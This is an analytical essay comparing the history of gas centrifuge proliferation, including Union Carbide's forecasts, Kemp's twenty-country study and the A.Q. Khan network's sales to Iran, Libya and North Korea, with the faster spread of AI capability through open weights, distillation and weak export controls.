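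That year, American officials began to treat centrifuges as a serious route to the bomb. The AEC believed that West Germany had the most advanced programme in the world, and the Germans and the Dutch were both working openly. They wanted to make their own reactor fuel instead of buying it from the United States. American secrecy would achieve little if anyone could learn the same things from European engineers.

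The United States therefore asked its allies to keep their centrifuge work secret too, and in 1960 and 1961 it reached an informal understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted that governments could control the technology, because an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop it independently, but he thought secrecy was "worth trying". British experts later pointed out that a country could already use public information to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still produce weapons material. The understanding therefore came too late to protect the basic machine, though it could still protect later improvements.

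On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop centrifuges together. Their industrial partners founded the enrichment company Urenco the following year. Urenco's designs stayed secret only until the mid-1970s, when A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole them.

### How long the United States expected other countries to take

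The AEC asked Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge plant, how soon other countries could build a bomb with centrifuges. Union Carbide gave separate estimates for highly industrial, intermediate and non-industrial countries. The 1960 estimates and a 1964 revision appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

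| Type of country | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast without American know-how | 1964 forecast with American know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

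The revision raised most of the estimates. It also estimated that keeping American know-how from an industrial country would delay it by three years, and an intermediate country by two. For this reason, Union Carbide's *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) recommended continued secrecy and export controls. It warned that publishing the results of the previous three years would increase the number of countries able to build a bomb this way and shorten the time they needed.

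By then Union Carbide had built centrifuges based on Zippe's work and connected them in a cascade. The AEC had paid for the work after the company's first forecast. In 1960 the company had found no sign that anyone had ever run even two centrifuges together. According to Kemp's history of the project, a team of at most 15 people learned to make every component and had a cascade running within 15 months.

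The team's fifteen months cannot be compared directly with the five years forecast for an industrial country, because the forecasts include building a full plant and producing enough material for a weapon, while the team built only a small test cascade. It also had Zippe's results and the resources of the American nuclear programme. Still, developing the machine was supposed to be the most uncertain step, and a small group finished it quickly. A General Electric study from the same period had allowed three years for development alone, although its goal of matching the price of existing plants was harder.

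None of these forecasts implied that the technology would take decades to spread. In 1960, an AEC official estimated that 20 to 30 countries already had the skills to develop centrifuges. If they had all started then and taken as long as the 1964 forecast allowed, they would have finished by about 1970.

### Kemp's twenty countries

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. Kemp bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including Pakistan's and Iran's.

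The basic design of the gas centrifuge has barely changed since the 1960s, while most countries have become better at engineering. Building a centrifuge in the 1950s required some of the best manufacturing tools available. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary industry acquired tools that were more than good enough.

The cost of building a small centrifuge plant also seems to have fallen. Levin and colleagues estimated in 1964 that a plant able to supply at least one weapon a year would cost about $43.5 million, or roughly $330 million in 2014 prices. By 2014, Kemp thought a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. These estimates imply that the cost fell by 5% to 6% a year, whereas AI costs fall several-fold a year. The actual decline may have been slower, because the 1964 figure probably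 includes supporting plants that Kemp's leaves out.

Accounts of Kemp's study differ on how many countries succeeded alone. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help, and thinks that several of the others could have done so too. MIT News and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) refer to 21 programmes. Nextgov reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which is a slightly different test from doing without foreign help. Either way, the share is about two-thirds.

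In Kemp's view, the remaining difficulty was running a research programme. Engineers have to test a design, find out why it fails and try again, and their government has to let them do this competently. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political and bureaucratic institutions held them back more than the technology did.

The historical record supports Kemp's conclusion better for industrial countries than for poor ones. Italy and Sweden were among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and Union Carbide had put Sweden in its most capable group in 1960. Their success doesn't show that a country with few engineers could do the same. A study of countries that started centrifuge programmes also leaves out any that gave up the idea before starting, perhaps because they thought they couldn't buy what they needed.

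### What export controls can still do

Before Kemp's study, many experts thought countries depended heavily on imports. Introducing a discussion with the proliferation researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, Carnegie (2010) said that countries and groups seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes on their own.

This can be reconciled with Kemp's findings. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. The countries that worried governments most (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea) all received help. Controls could therefore matter a great deal for the countries most likely to build weapons, even if most centrifuge programmes never needed imports.

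Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* explains why foreign help often achieves little. Blueprints and parts don't convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only by doing the work. Using them also requires factories, materials and engineers like those in the country they came from. The countries that seek foreign help tend to be the least able to use it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that independent programmes took two years on average to develop a simple centrifuge, while Pakistan took six to complete a more complicated one based on stolen plans.

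Montgomery argues that export controls and sabotage do the most damage when a country struggles to make its own parts. It then has to find foreign suppliers, who may refuse to sell and whose sales can alert intelligence agencies. Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that technological barriers can worsen a government's internal weaknesses, and he thinks controls did this in Libya and perhaps Iraq.

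Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls either. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that they make the work more arduous, because a country has to develop centrifuges itself and spend time solving problems. He also thinks they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other ways of making weapons material. But he objects to relying on controls as the main defence, since he thinks they "cannot possibly hold up forever".

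The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much delay controls cause. Union Carbide's estimate of two to three years is one of the few numerical ones, but it covers only the value of American know-how and dates from a time when far fewer countries had modern industry. The delay is probably shorter for a competent industrial country today, but a badly organised programme that depends on imports could take much longer or fail.

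### Why capable countries stopped short

Many countries didn't need centrifuges because they could buy enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues note that buying it is often cheaper than building a national plant, and that most countries are satisfied with this arrangement. But the price difference alone wouldn't stop a government that distrusted its suppliers, because even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, it would raise the cost of nuclear power by less than 10%.

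In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might build nuclear weapons within a decade. The US Defense Department's forecast that year was lower, at eight new nuclear powers and twelve in total. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), although several others ran secret programmes and gave them up.

The Defense Department had expected some countries to hold back because of the cost, the lack of a military need, legal restrictions, the reaction abroad and moral pressure. Later explanations are similar. Kemp thinks that most countries without a serious enemy value their economic and security ties with the United States and its partners more than a bomb. Some are content to know they could build one if they had to. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds that over five decades most countries that could produce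 weapons material put off the decision to build a bomb or decided against it.

Alliances also slowed the spread, since a country under American protection had less need for its own weapons. Dalton (2026) credits security alliances, international institutions and domestic laws with limiting the number of nuclear powers, and notes that the United States often worked with the Soviet Union on this. Italy and Sweden both considered building nuclear weapons between the 1960s and the 1980s but eventually dropped the idea. Jenkins emphasises the NPT, which lets a country give up the bomb with some confidence that its neighbours are doing the same.

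These causes are hard to separate, and Montgomery acknowledges that a lack of motive is inherently difficult to study. He still thinks it was a major reason why Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany never got beyond exploring the option. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain most of these cases, since Union Carbide's analysts had put Japan, Sweden and West Germany in the group that needed no outside help.

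Withholding centrifuges also made some governments want them more. Wood and colleagues describe how the effort to keep the technology from Iran and Pakistan turned it into a symbol of national power, which both governments used to win support at home. Many countries without nuclear weapons also felt let down by the NPT's bargain, because they had received less help with nuclear energy than they expected and the nuclear powers hadn't disarmed. Some presented their own centrifuge programmes as a protest against that inequality.

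## What did the A.Q. Khan network sell, and how soon could its buyers use it?

Kemp estimates that countries that developed a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average. From 1987, governments could instead buy the technology from A.Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had taken Urenco's designs to Pakistan, and Iran, Libya and North Korea did. Iran took 16 years to go from its first drawings to testing ten linked machines, and Libya never completed a cascade.

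### From a Dutch contractor to Kahuta

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without official clearance (Laufer 2005, *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). In late 1974 he spent 16 days unsupervised, translating documents on two German centrifuges.

According to a British government file summarised in *Part 1: the Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, Khan got this work through a misunderstanding about his security clearance. He could take papers home, where his wife helped translate them, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. Dutch vetting was designed to protect classified information in general, not to keep a particular technology out of other countries.

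India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. FDO moved him off centrifuge work in October 1975. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Pakistan couldn't make many of the centrifuge parts itself, so it needed suppliers as well as blueprints. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes Khan's purchasing agents visiting European businessmen at home with Urenco's drawings and offering more than the asking price. Pakistan also bought a whole West German plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges as a gas.

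Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and its plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978. But according to *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004), Pakistan seems to have begun producing highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, only in 1985 or 1986. Even with stolen designs, a list of suppliers and strong government support, Pakistan took about ten years to produce it.

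### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan later replaced its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which had a steel rotor instead of an aluminium one and could do about twice as much enrichment. This left Khan with surplus P-1s to sell. His laboratory also published technical papers containing details that Western governments would have classified. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) suggests that these papers may have served as advertising.

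Khan depended on European businessmen who had already made money supplying Pakistan. Corera found that they seemed to drive the first known sale, made to Iran in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Khan wasn't there and received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Other governments turned the network down. Iraq received an offer of centrifuge help and a bomb design in 1990 but suspected a sting.

The largest package went to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein list finished centrifuges, a complete enrichment plant, a workshop for making more machines, uranium hexafluoride, training, technical support and a nuclear weapon design. The network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost every centrifuge part.

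Each P-2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so Libya's order for 10,000 machines meant making or buying about a million parts. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, agreed in December 2001 to make 25,000 of the parts for $13 million. Its representatives later said they had believed the parts were for Dubai's oil and gas industry.

### Iran

Iran told the IAEA that it decided in 1985 to develop centrifuges. The IAEA (2006) reported that the network's 1987 offer included a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran maintains that it received only drawings and some parts of two centrifuges.

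Iran then assigned only three researchers to the project until 1993 and didn't ask the network for help with technical problems, according to its account in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). Iran also said that more P-1 equipment arrived between 1994 and 1996. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of it.

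Iran's early centrifuges kept crashing, which its officials blamed on poor components. In 1996 the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the P-2 centrifuge to make up for the bad parts. Iran said it did nothing with the drawings until 2002, because it couldn't yet manufacture the machine.

Iran successfully tested P-1 centrifuges only at the end of the 1990s. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran began testing them with uranium gas in 1999. By 2002 it had enriched uranium to 1.2% uranium-235, only slightly above the natural level.

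In February 2003 Iran was still building two plants at Natanz. It had installed just over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in the pilot plant, and the commercial plant was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. That August Iran began testing its first small cascade at Natanz, which had ten centrifuges. By November 2007 it had installed 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades of 164 and had fed uranium gas into every cascade.

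*A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2021) reports that those machines had very low output and failure rates that often exceeded 20% a year. At 20%, Iran would have had to replace about 600 of its 2,952 machines every year. A country losing centrifuges that fast needs to be able to make them, no matter how many it has bought.

Iran's account of a small, slow programme may be misleading. Until August 2003, Iran told inspectors that the work began in 1997 and used only public information. It also said it had imported about 2,000 components and no complete centrifuges, but Albright and colleagues estimate that it imported several hundred complete machines. If they are right, Iran's progress was even slower relative to the help it received.

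### Libya

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) reports that Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. A senior Libyan official thought the scientific and industrial requirements too demanding, and Libya declined. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they had not produced a working centrifuge by the time he left.

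Libya received some P-1 centrifuge designs and components in January 1991. A UN embargo in 1992 helped stop the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya contacted the network again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and components for another 200.

Libya took until October 2000 to test a single P-1 centrifuge successfully. It then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but hadn't completed any of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

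Meanwhile, Libya had ordered a far larger plant. Two sample P-2s arrived in September 2000, one of them without the coating that protects a centrifuge from corrosive uranium gas. Libya ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the network never delivered the rotating ones.

On 4 October 2003 the German ship BBC China, on its way to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) recounts that American and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge components. They missed another container of P-2 components, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had already approached Britain in March 2003, and its negotiators learned from the seizure how much the West knew. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003.

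In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found all of Libya's P-2 components and workshop equipment in unopened boxes, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This is weak evidence of incompetence, because Libya lacked the rotating parts and nobody could have assembled a P-2 without them. The P-1s are better evidence, because Libya had 20 finished machines and still took about three years to test one successfully.

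Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if it had continued and nobody had exposed the network. They calculated that 10,000 P-2 centrifuges could make about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. That would take at least 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year, even if the plant wasted none. Libya had plenty of uranium concentrate, but it had received only about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and had no way of making more. Their forecast therefore depended on the network delivering much more than it had by 2003.

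### North Korea

Pakistan began working with North Korea on missiles in 1992, and Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times. He is widely believed to have traded centrifuge technology for help with a missile that could reach deep into India. Laufer gives 1997 as a highly uncertain date for the first nuclear transfers, while an American intelligence estimate was that North Korea started its centrifuge programme only in 2000. Pakistan's government says the transfers ended in 2001, but according to other accounts they continued until 2003.

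According to RUSI, the network delivered about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment to North Korea around 2000. North Korea also tried to buy enough aluminium tubing from Germany for about 4,000 centrifuges, but the authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt in 2003. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme.

In 2010 the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited a North Korean plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running. North Korea may therefore have needed ten years or less to turn a few sample machines into a large plant. Nobody outside North Korea knows when those centrifuges started working, whether the plant was the country's first, or how much of the plant came from abroad.

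### Comparing the buyers

The table includes Pakistan for comparison, since it used stolen designs and bought many of its parts. The dates for Iran and Libya come mostly from what those governments told the IAEA.

| Country | Received designs | Received machines or parts | First success | First cascade | Production at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | From 1975 | 1978, first enrichment | Plant operating by 1981 | 1985–86, highly enriched uranium |
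| Iran | 1987 | A few parts in 1987, many more in 1994–96 | Late 1990s, mechanical tests | August 2003, ten machines | 2007, about 3,000 machines |
| Libya | 1991 | Some parts in 1991, 20 assembled machines in 1997 | October 2000, one machine | Never completed | Never |
| North Korea | Uncertain, perhaps 1997 | About 2000 | Unknown | Unknown | By 2010, about 2,000 machines |

Iran took 20 years to get from designs to a large plant, twice as long as Pakistan took to produce highly enriched uranium. After 12 years, Libya had neither a large plant nor highly enriched uranium.

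### Why buying the equipment wasn't enough

The network tried to sell skill as well as hardware. Libyans attended training courses on several continents, and Iran's suppliers are believed to have taught its engineers to use specialised machine tools. But courses couldn't replace the tacit knowledge that engineers gain by building and breaking centrifuges.

Organisation mattered too. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan worked only on enrichment in its early years, and he controlled it himself. Libya repeatedly reorganised the bodies in charge of its nuclear programme between 1986 and 2003, and lost many of its records in the process. This fits Kemp's view that Libya's institutions held the programme back.

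Other problems also slowed the buyers. Iran had few people working on centrifuges, Libya was under an embargo, and some of Khan's goods were so bad that he had to replace them. The effects of these problems are hard to separate from those of a lack of practical skill. Iran's P-2 drawings are perhaps the clearest case of that lack, because Iran had a full set from 1996 but, by its own account, lacked the ability to use them for six years.

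Albright and Hinderstein take a more alarming view of the network. They argue that it let Iran skip many difficult research steps, and that both Iran and Libya would have struggled badly without it. This is compatible with the slow timings, because Khan may have saved Iran many years and still left it with more than a decade of work. The countries that developed centrifuges on their own in two years were often more industrialised than his customers, so their speed doesn't show how long Iran would have taken without him.

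### How much did Pakistan's government know?

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. President Musharraf pardoned him and placed him under house arrest. The government maintained that he had acted without its knowledge, but it didn't let the IAEA or foreign investigators interview him.

Many experts doubt this account. Military personnel from Khan's laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, and Pakistan exempted defence programmes from its normal export controls. In 1999 the government published an advertisement on procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Khan reportedly claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, had known about the exchange with North Korea, but Karamat denied it.

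The Pakistani government's involvement may have differed from one customer to another. Braun and Chyba would find it surprising if Khan had traded with North Korea without approval from above, since Pakistan's armed forces gained a missile from the exchange. Corera thinks officials had a good idea of that deal, but that Khan largely acted alone and the Libyan sale was more of a private business. Musharraf admitted that suspicions about Khan's dealings were a critical factor in Khan's removal from the laboratory in 2001. The government therefore had suspicions about Khan nearly three years before he confessed, and shipments to Libya continued in the meantime.

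The dispute over whether Pakistan's leaders approved Khan's sales matters for any agreement that asks governments not to pass on a technology. If the leaders did approve, other countries could have tried to stop the sales by pressuring them. If Khan acted alone, even a government that meant to keep its promise could have failed.

### Trade among developing states

Export controls traditionally relied on a fairly small group of industrial countries refusing to sell. Braun and Chyba call sales from within this group first-tier proliferation, and proliferation from states and companies outside it second-tier. Braun and Chyba are mainly concerned with "proliferation rings", in which developing countries trade nuclear and missile technologies with one another to get what each lacks.

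Braun and Chyba argue that countries weaken supplier controls in stages when they trade nuclear and missile technology with each other. A country with centrifuges but no suitable missile can exchange one for the other, as Pakistan reportedly did with North Korea. Both save development time and money, and other governments have less time to react. As more of these countries learn to make what they once imported, they need the original suppliers less. Braun and Chyba expected this trade to make existing export controls irrelevant if it continued unchecked. Governments would then have to rely more on reducing countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

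Khan's network hadn't reached that point. Most of the machine tools and other equipment for Libya's workshop came from Europe, and European engineers were central to the business. Companies in South Africa and Turkey also worked for the network, and both countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These sales were more a sign that existing suppliers enforced their controls badly than that buyers no longer needed those suppliers.

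Suppliers could still hinder a buyer by refusing to sell. The Iranian contractor who worked on the P-2 in 2002 and 2003 found most of his materials in Iran, but suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands of magnets.

Braun and Chyba left open whether Khan's network was a one-off or a sign of what was coming. In 2023 RUSI observed that nothing quite like it had appeared in the two decades since the seizure at Taranto. Iran and North Korea had instead expanded their programmes by buying goods through their own covert networks, much as Khan had done for Pakistan in the 1970s. North Korea, which had already helped Syria build a reactor, could still become a supplier.

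The network's documents may also have outlasted it. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. The United States shipped Libya's centrifuges and related equipment out of the country in early 2004, but investigators could not tell how many copies of the files remained.

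## Why is AI capability spreading faster than centrifuges did?

The files Khan's network left behind were instructions for building a machine. A model's weights are also files, but they are the finished product, and anyone with suitable computers can run them. That explains much of why AI capability is spreading faster than centrifuges did, though how much faster depends on which milestones one compares.

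| Interval | Gas centrifuge | AI | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success to second independent success | About 11 years (1941 to 1952) | 130 days (o1-preview to R1) | Roughly |
| Leaked or published design to working copy | 15 months to about 12 years | About 100 days | Partly, because the copiers could use the original |
| Working copy to large-scale use | 7 to 12 years | No good measure | No |
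| First success to general availability | About 30 to 50 years | 2 to 8 months by download, 4 or 5 years by training | Only for training |

### Four intervals

Jesse Beams separated uranium isotopes in Virginia in 1941. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) dates the Soviet breakthrough to early 1952, about 11 years later. The Soviet success was bigger, because the Soviet machine ran reliably and Beams' didn't. German scientists also worked on centrifuges during the war, and if they separated uranium before the Soviets did, the gap would be shorter. The next reliable machines in the West don't provide a cleaner date, because Gernot Zippe brought the Soviet design with him. DeepSeek wasn't fully independent either, since it had learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 what kind of training to try.

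The second interval starts when outsiders get a design. DeepSeek published R1's method in January 2025 but withheld the training data and many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the projects that tried to replace what was missing. Typically, a group collected mathematics and programming questions, had R1 write out solutions, discarded the wrong ones and trained an open-weight model on the rest. One project, AM, used 1.4 million examples. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% on the 2024 AIME, the high school mathematics exam, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Another, Light-R1, reached 73.0% with fewer than 80,000 examples.

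Some of these scores may be too high because the training data may have included test questions. Among the projects that built such training sets, Zhang and colleagues found only two that reported properly removing them. Light-R1 was one of the two, so its result is more reliable than AM's.

Most of these groups were copying R1's smaller offshoots, using worked solutions from R1. A few tried the reinforcement learning instead. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes TinyZero, a low-cost attempt at the University of California, Berkeley, to reproduce R1-Zero's abilities.

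Centrifuge engineers could not use the original machine to make parts for the copy. The Union Carbide team came closest to that advantage because it had Zippe's results, but it still needed 15 months to get a cascade running. Iraq started its programme in the summer of 1987. According to Wood and colleagues, it had help from several disaffected German engineers and tested a modified version of an old Urenco design only days before the war of January 1991. Khan's customers took even longer than Iraq did.

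Someone who copies the weights skips this interval. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 753 gigabytes, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in under two hours.

The third interval, from a working copy to large-scale use, has no fair AI equivalent. After the 1952 breakthrough, the Soviet government waited until October 1955 to order a pilot plant with 2,435 centrifuges. In 1960 it ordered a large plant, which started up in stages between 1962 and 1964. Bukharin reports that the older gaseous diffusion method stayed in use until the late 1980s or early 1990s, almost 40 years after the breakthrough. A company that already owns enough chips can put a downloaded model into service the same day. People downloaded R1 10.9 million times in under eight months, but download counts don't measure how much anyone used it.

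Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Users get access to it (diffusion), put it to work (adoption), and change their existing systems to make use of it (integration). Other countries then try to limit or reverse the effects (stabilisation). Open weights greatly shorten diffusion, but they help much less when a ministry has to reorganise its work around a model.

For the fourth interval, the centrifuge and AI figures measure different things. Kemp estimates that an ordinary country became able to build a centrifuge in the 1970s and 1980s. The AI lags of two to eight months measure how long it took until people could download a model that somebody else had trained. A closer equivalent is the time until a much smaller developer could afford to train an equally good model. If training costs fall 2.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's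 budget has to wait about four or five years.

The cost of a small centrifuge plant seems to have fallen by only 5% to 6% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold drop would take 75 to 90 years. AI would therefore have spread much faster than centrifuges even if nobody had published model weights. Publishing the weights shortens the remaining wait from years to months.

### What the copy contains

Khan's stolen plans were much less useful than a centrifuge would have been. Montgomery notes that they were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. They also didn't include the reasons Urenco's engineers had chosen a particular material or dimension, which Pakistan had to work out by trial and error.

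A model's weights already contain the results of its developer's trial and error, so a user can get the same answers without knowing why the developer chose a certain mix of training text. Weights can also be copied exactly, whereas each new centrifuge has to be built and eventually wears out. Bukharin puts the working life of the Soviet Union's fifth-generation centrifuges at less than 25 years.

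Buying parts also gave other governments a chance to notice a centrifuge programme. Because Khan's customers all used similar components, their orders were a recognisable warning sign. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and Montgomery writes that they tracked the cargo of the BBC China from the factory. Governments can't intercept a downloaded model at a port, or take it away afterwards as the United States took Libya's equipment.

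### Secrecy, profit and law

Centrifuge owners could make money without sharing their machines. Urenco sold enrichment as a service. So did the Soviet Union, which began enriching uranium for Western customers with a French contract in 1971 and kept its machines in the country. AI companies that sell access to closed models have a similar business, but some of their competitors attract customers by giving their models away.

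Governments also agreed to keep centrifuge designs secret. According to Burr, the informal understanding the United States reached with its allies in 1960 and 1961 was still in effect in 2015. It didn't stop Khan, but it covered the leading programmes outside the Soviet Union, which kept its own work secret.

No treaty or classification rule restricts AI weights in this way. The United States came closest in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls, created a category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explained that the rule didn't apply to weights freely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the bureau rescinded the rule in May 2025, while *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions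 Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the category as existing but unenforced. On either account, the category wasn't restricting anyone in June 2026.

The Commerce Department relied on other powers when it restricted two of Anthropic's models that month, and the Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether those powers covered the case. A customer who queries a model receives an answer, not the weights, and the department had not previously treated such remote use as an export. The same regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, so American export law is least able to restrict the models that spread most easily.

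### What a download leaves out

A country that downloads a model gets its abilities without learning how to train the next one. Pilz and colleagues point out that having a lot of computing power doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Talented engineers also have to divide the training among thousands of chips without letting some hold up the rest. Training a frontier model is much like developing a centrifuge, because both need scarce equipment and an organisation that can run experiments and learn from the failures.

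Pilz and colleagues expect that as leading AI developers publish less, their techniques will reach competitors through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Centrifuge designs also spread through people who moved between countries, such as Zippe and Khan.

The number of developers that can train a frontier model may therefore grow slowly even while the number of people using an earlier model grows quickly. A government that wants to know who could build the next dangerous model should look at chips and research teams. Download counts are more useful for judging who already has the current one.

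### Old centrifuges and old models

Urenco's first centrifuges each did one separative work unit (SWU) of enrichment a year or less. By 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International, its best machines were approaching 100. The designs Khan saw in 1974 could do an estimated two to five. Centrifuges based on those designs were already far from the best when Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998, but they had produced enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons.

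Old centrifuges can still make weapons-grade uranium because the enrichment level required doesn't change. Even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach it, as Wood and colleagues note, though it takes more of them to produce the same amount as newer machines. According to a 2004 estimate prepared for the Japanese government, 2,700 early centrifuges could produce 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in three years, enough for at least two bombs. That takes about 4,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which about 40 of Urenco's best machines could have supplied.

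Old centrifuges did lose commercial value. Bukharin estimates that Russia could enrich uranium for perhaps $20 per SWU in the early 2000s. The United States, which still used gaseous diffusion, paid about $70. A power company has no reason to buy from the more expensive plant. Old technology therefore loses value when its owner has to do better than somebody else, but not when the owner only needs it to do a fixed job.

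Much more of AI's value is competitive. A software company that uses last year's model has to compete with companies that use this year's. An intelligence service that uses an old model to break into networks may find that the defenders have used a newer one to fix the flaws. When newer models surpassed Claude Mythos Preview, it lost its advantage over other models, but its abilities and its usefulness for any job it could already do stayed the same.

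Other uses of AI are more like enriching uranium to a fixed level. A model that can translate a clinic's leaflets this year will translate them just as well in five years. Likewise, a model that can write a working attack on a particular piece of software can still do so years later, and the attack will succeed wherever nobody has fixed the flaw. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

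An old AI model can thus remain dangerous for as long as an old centrifuge, even though the model soon has little value to a state that wants to keep up with the leaders.

### Should AI policy use the nuclear comparison at all?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against governing AI like nuclear technology. Its first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. This difference also helps explain why AI capability is spreading faster. Centrifuges spread slowly partly because most countries could buy enriched uranium and didn't want a bomb. Far more people have a use for a capable AI model, so more will look for a way around any restriction.

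The article's second reason is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that suppliers can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smuggling, Chinese chipmakers and better algorithms can weaken that control. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls can only buy time. If open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, controlling the few companies at the frontier won't prevent the uses that matter most.

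This argument is convincing for finished models but overstated for training. Despite the smuggling, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so chips can be at least partly withheld. The article may also overstate how much scarce materials limited the spread of centrifuges. If Kemp is right about how easily countries can now build them, other restraints, such as alliances and inspections, must be preventing much of the spread, and an AI agreement could try to use those too.

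The third reason is that even the crudest nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. This contrast fits competitive uses of AI better than it fits a fixed harmful ability, such as building a working exploit without help, which a model either has or lacks. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. For now, it favors adapting existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, over creating a nuclear-style agency.

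Wasil defends a more limited use of the comparison, treating the IAEA as a case study in how inspectors can check compliance with an agreement and how an agency can share information in an emergency. He doesn't assume that the same approach would work equally well for AI. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. Enforcement also depends on the great powers. When inspectors found Syria in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures at the UN Security Council.

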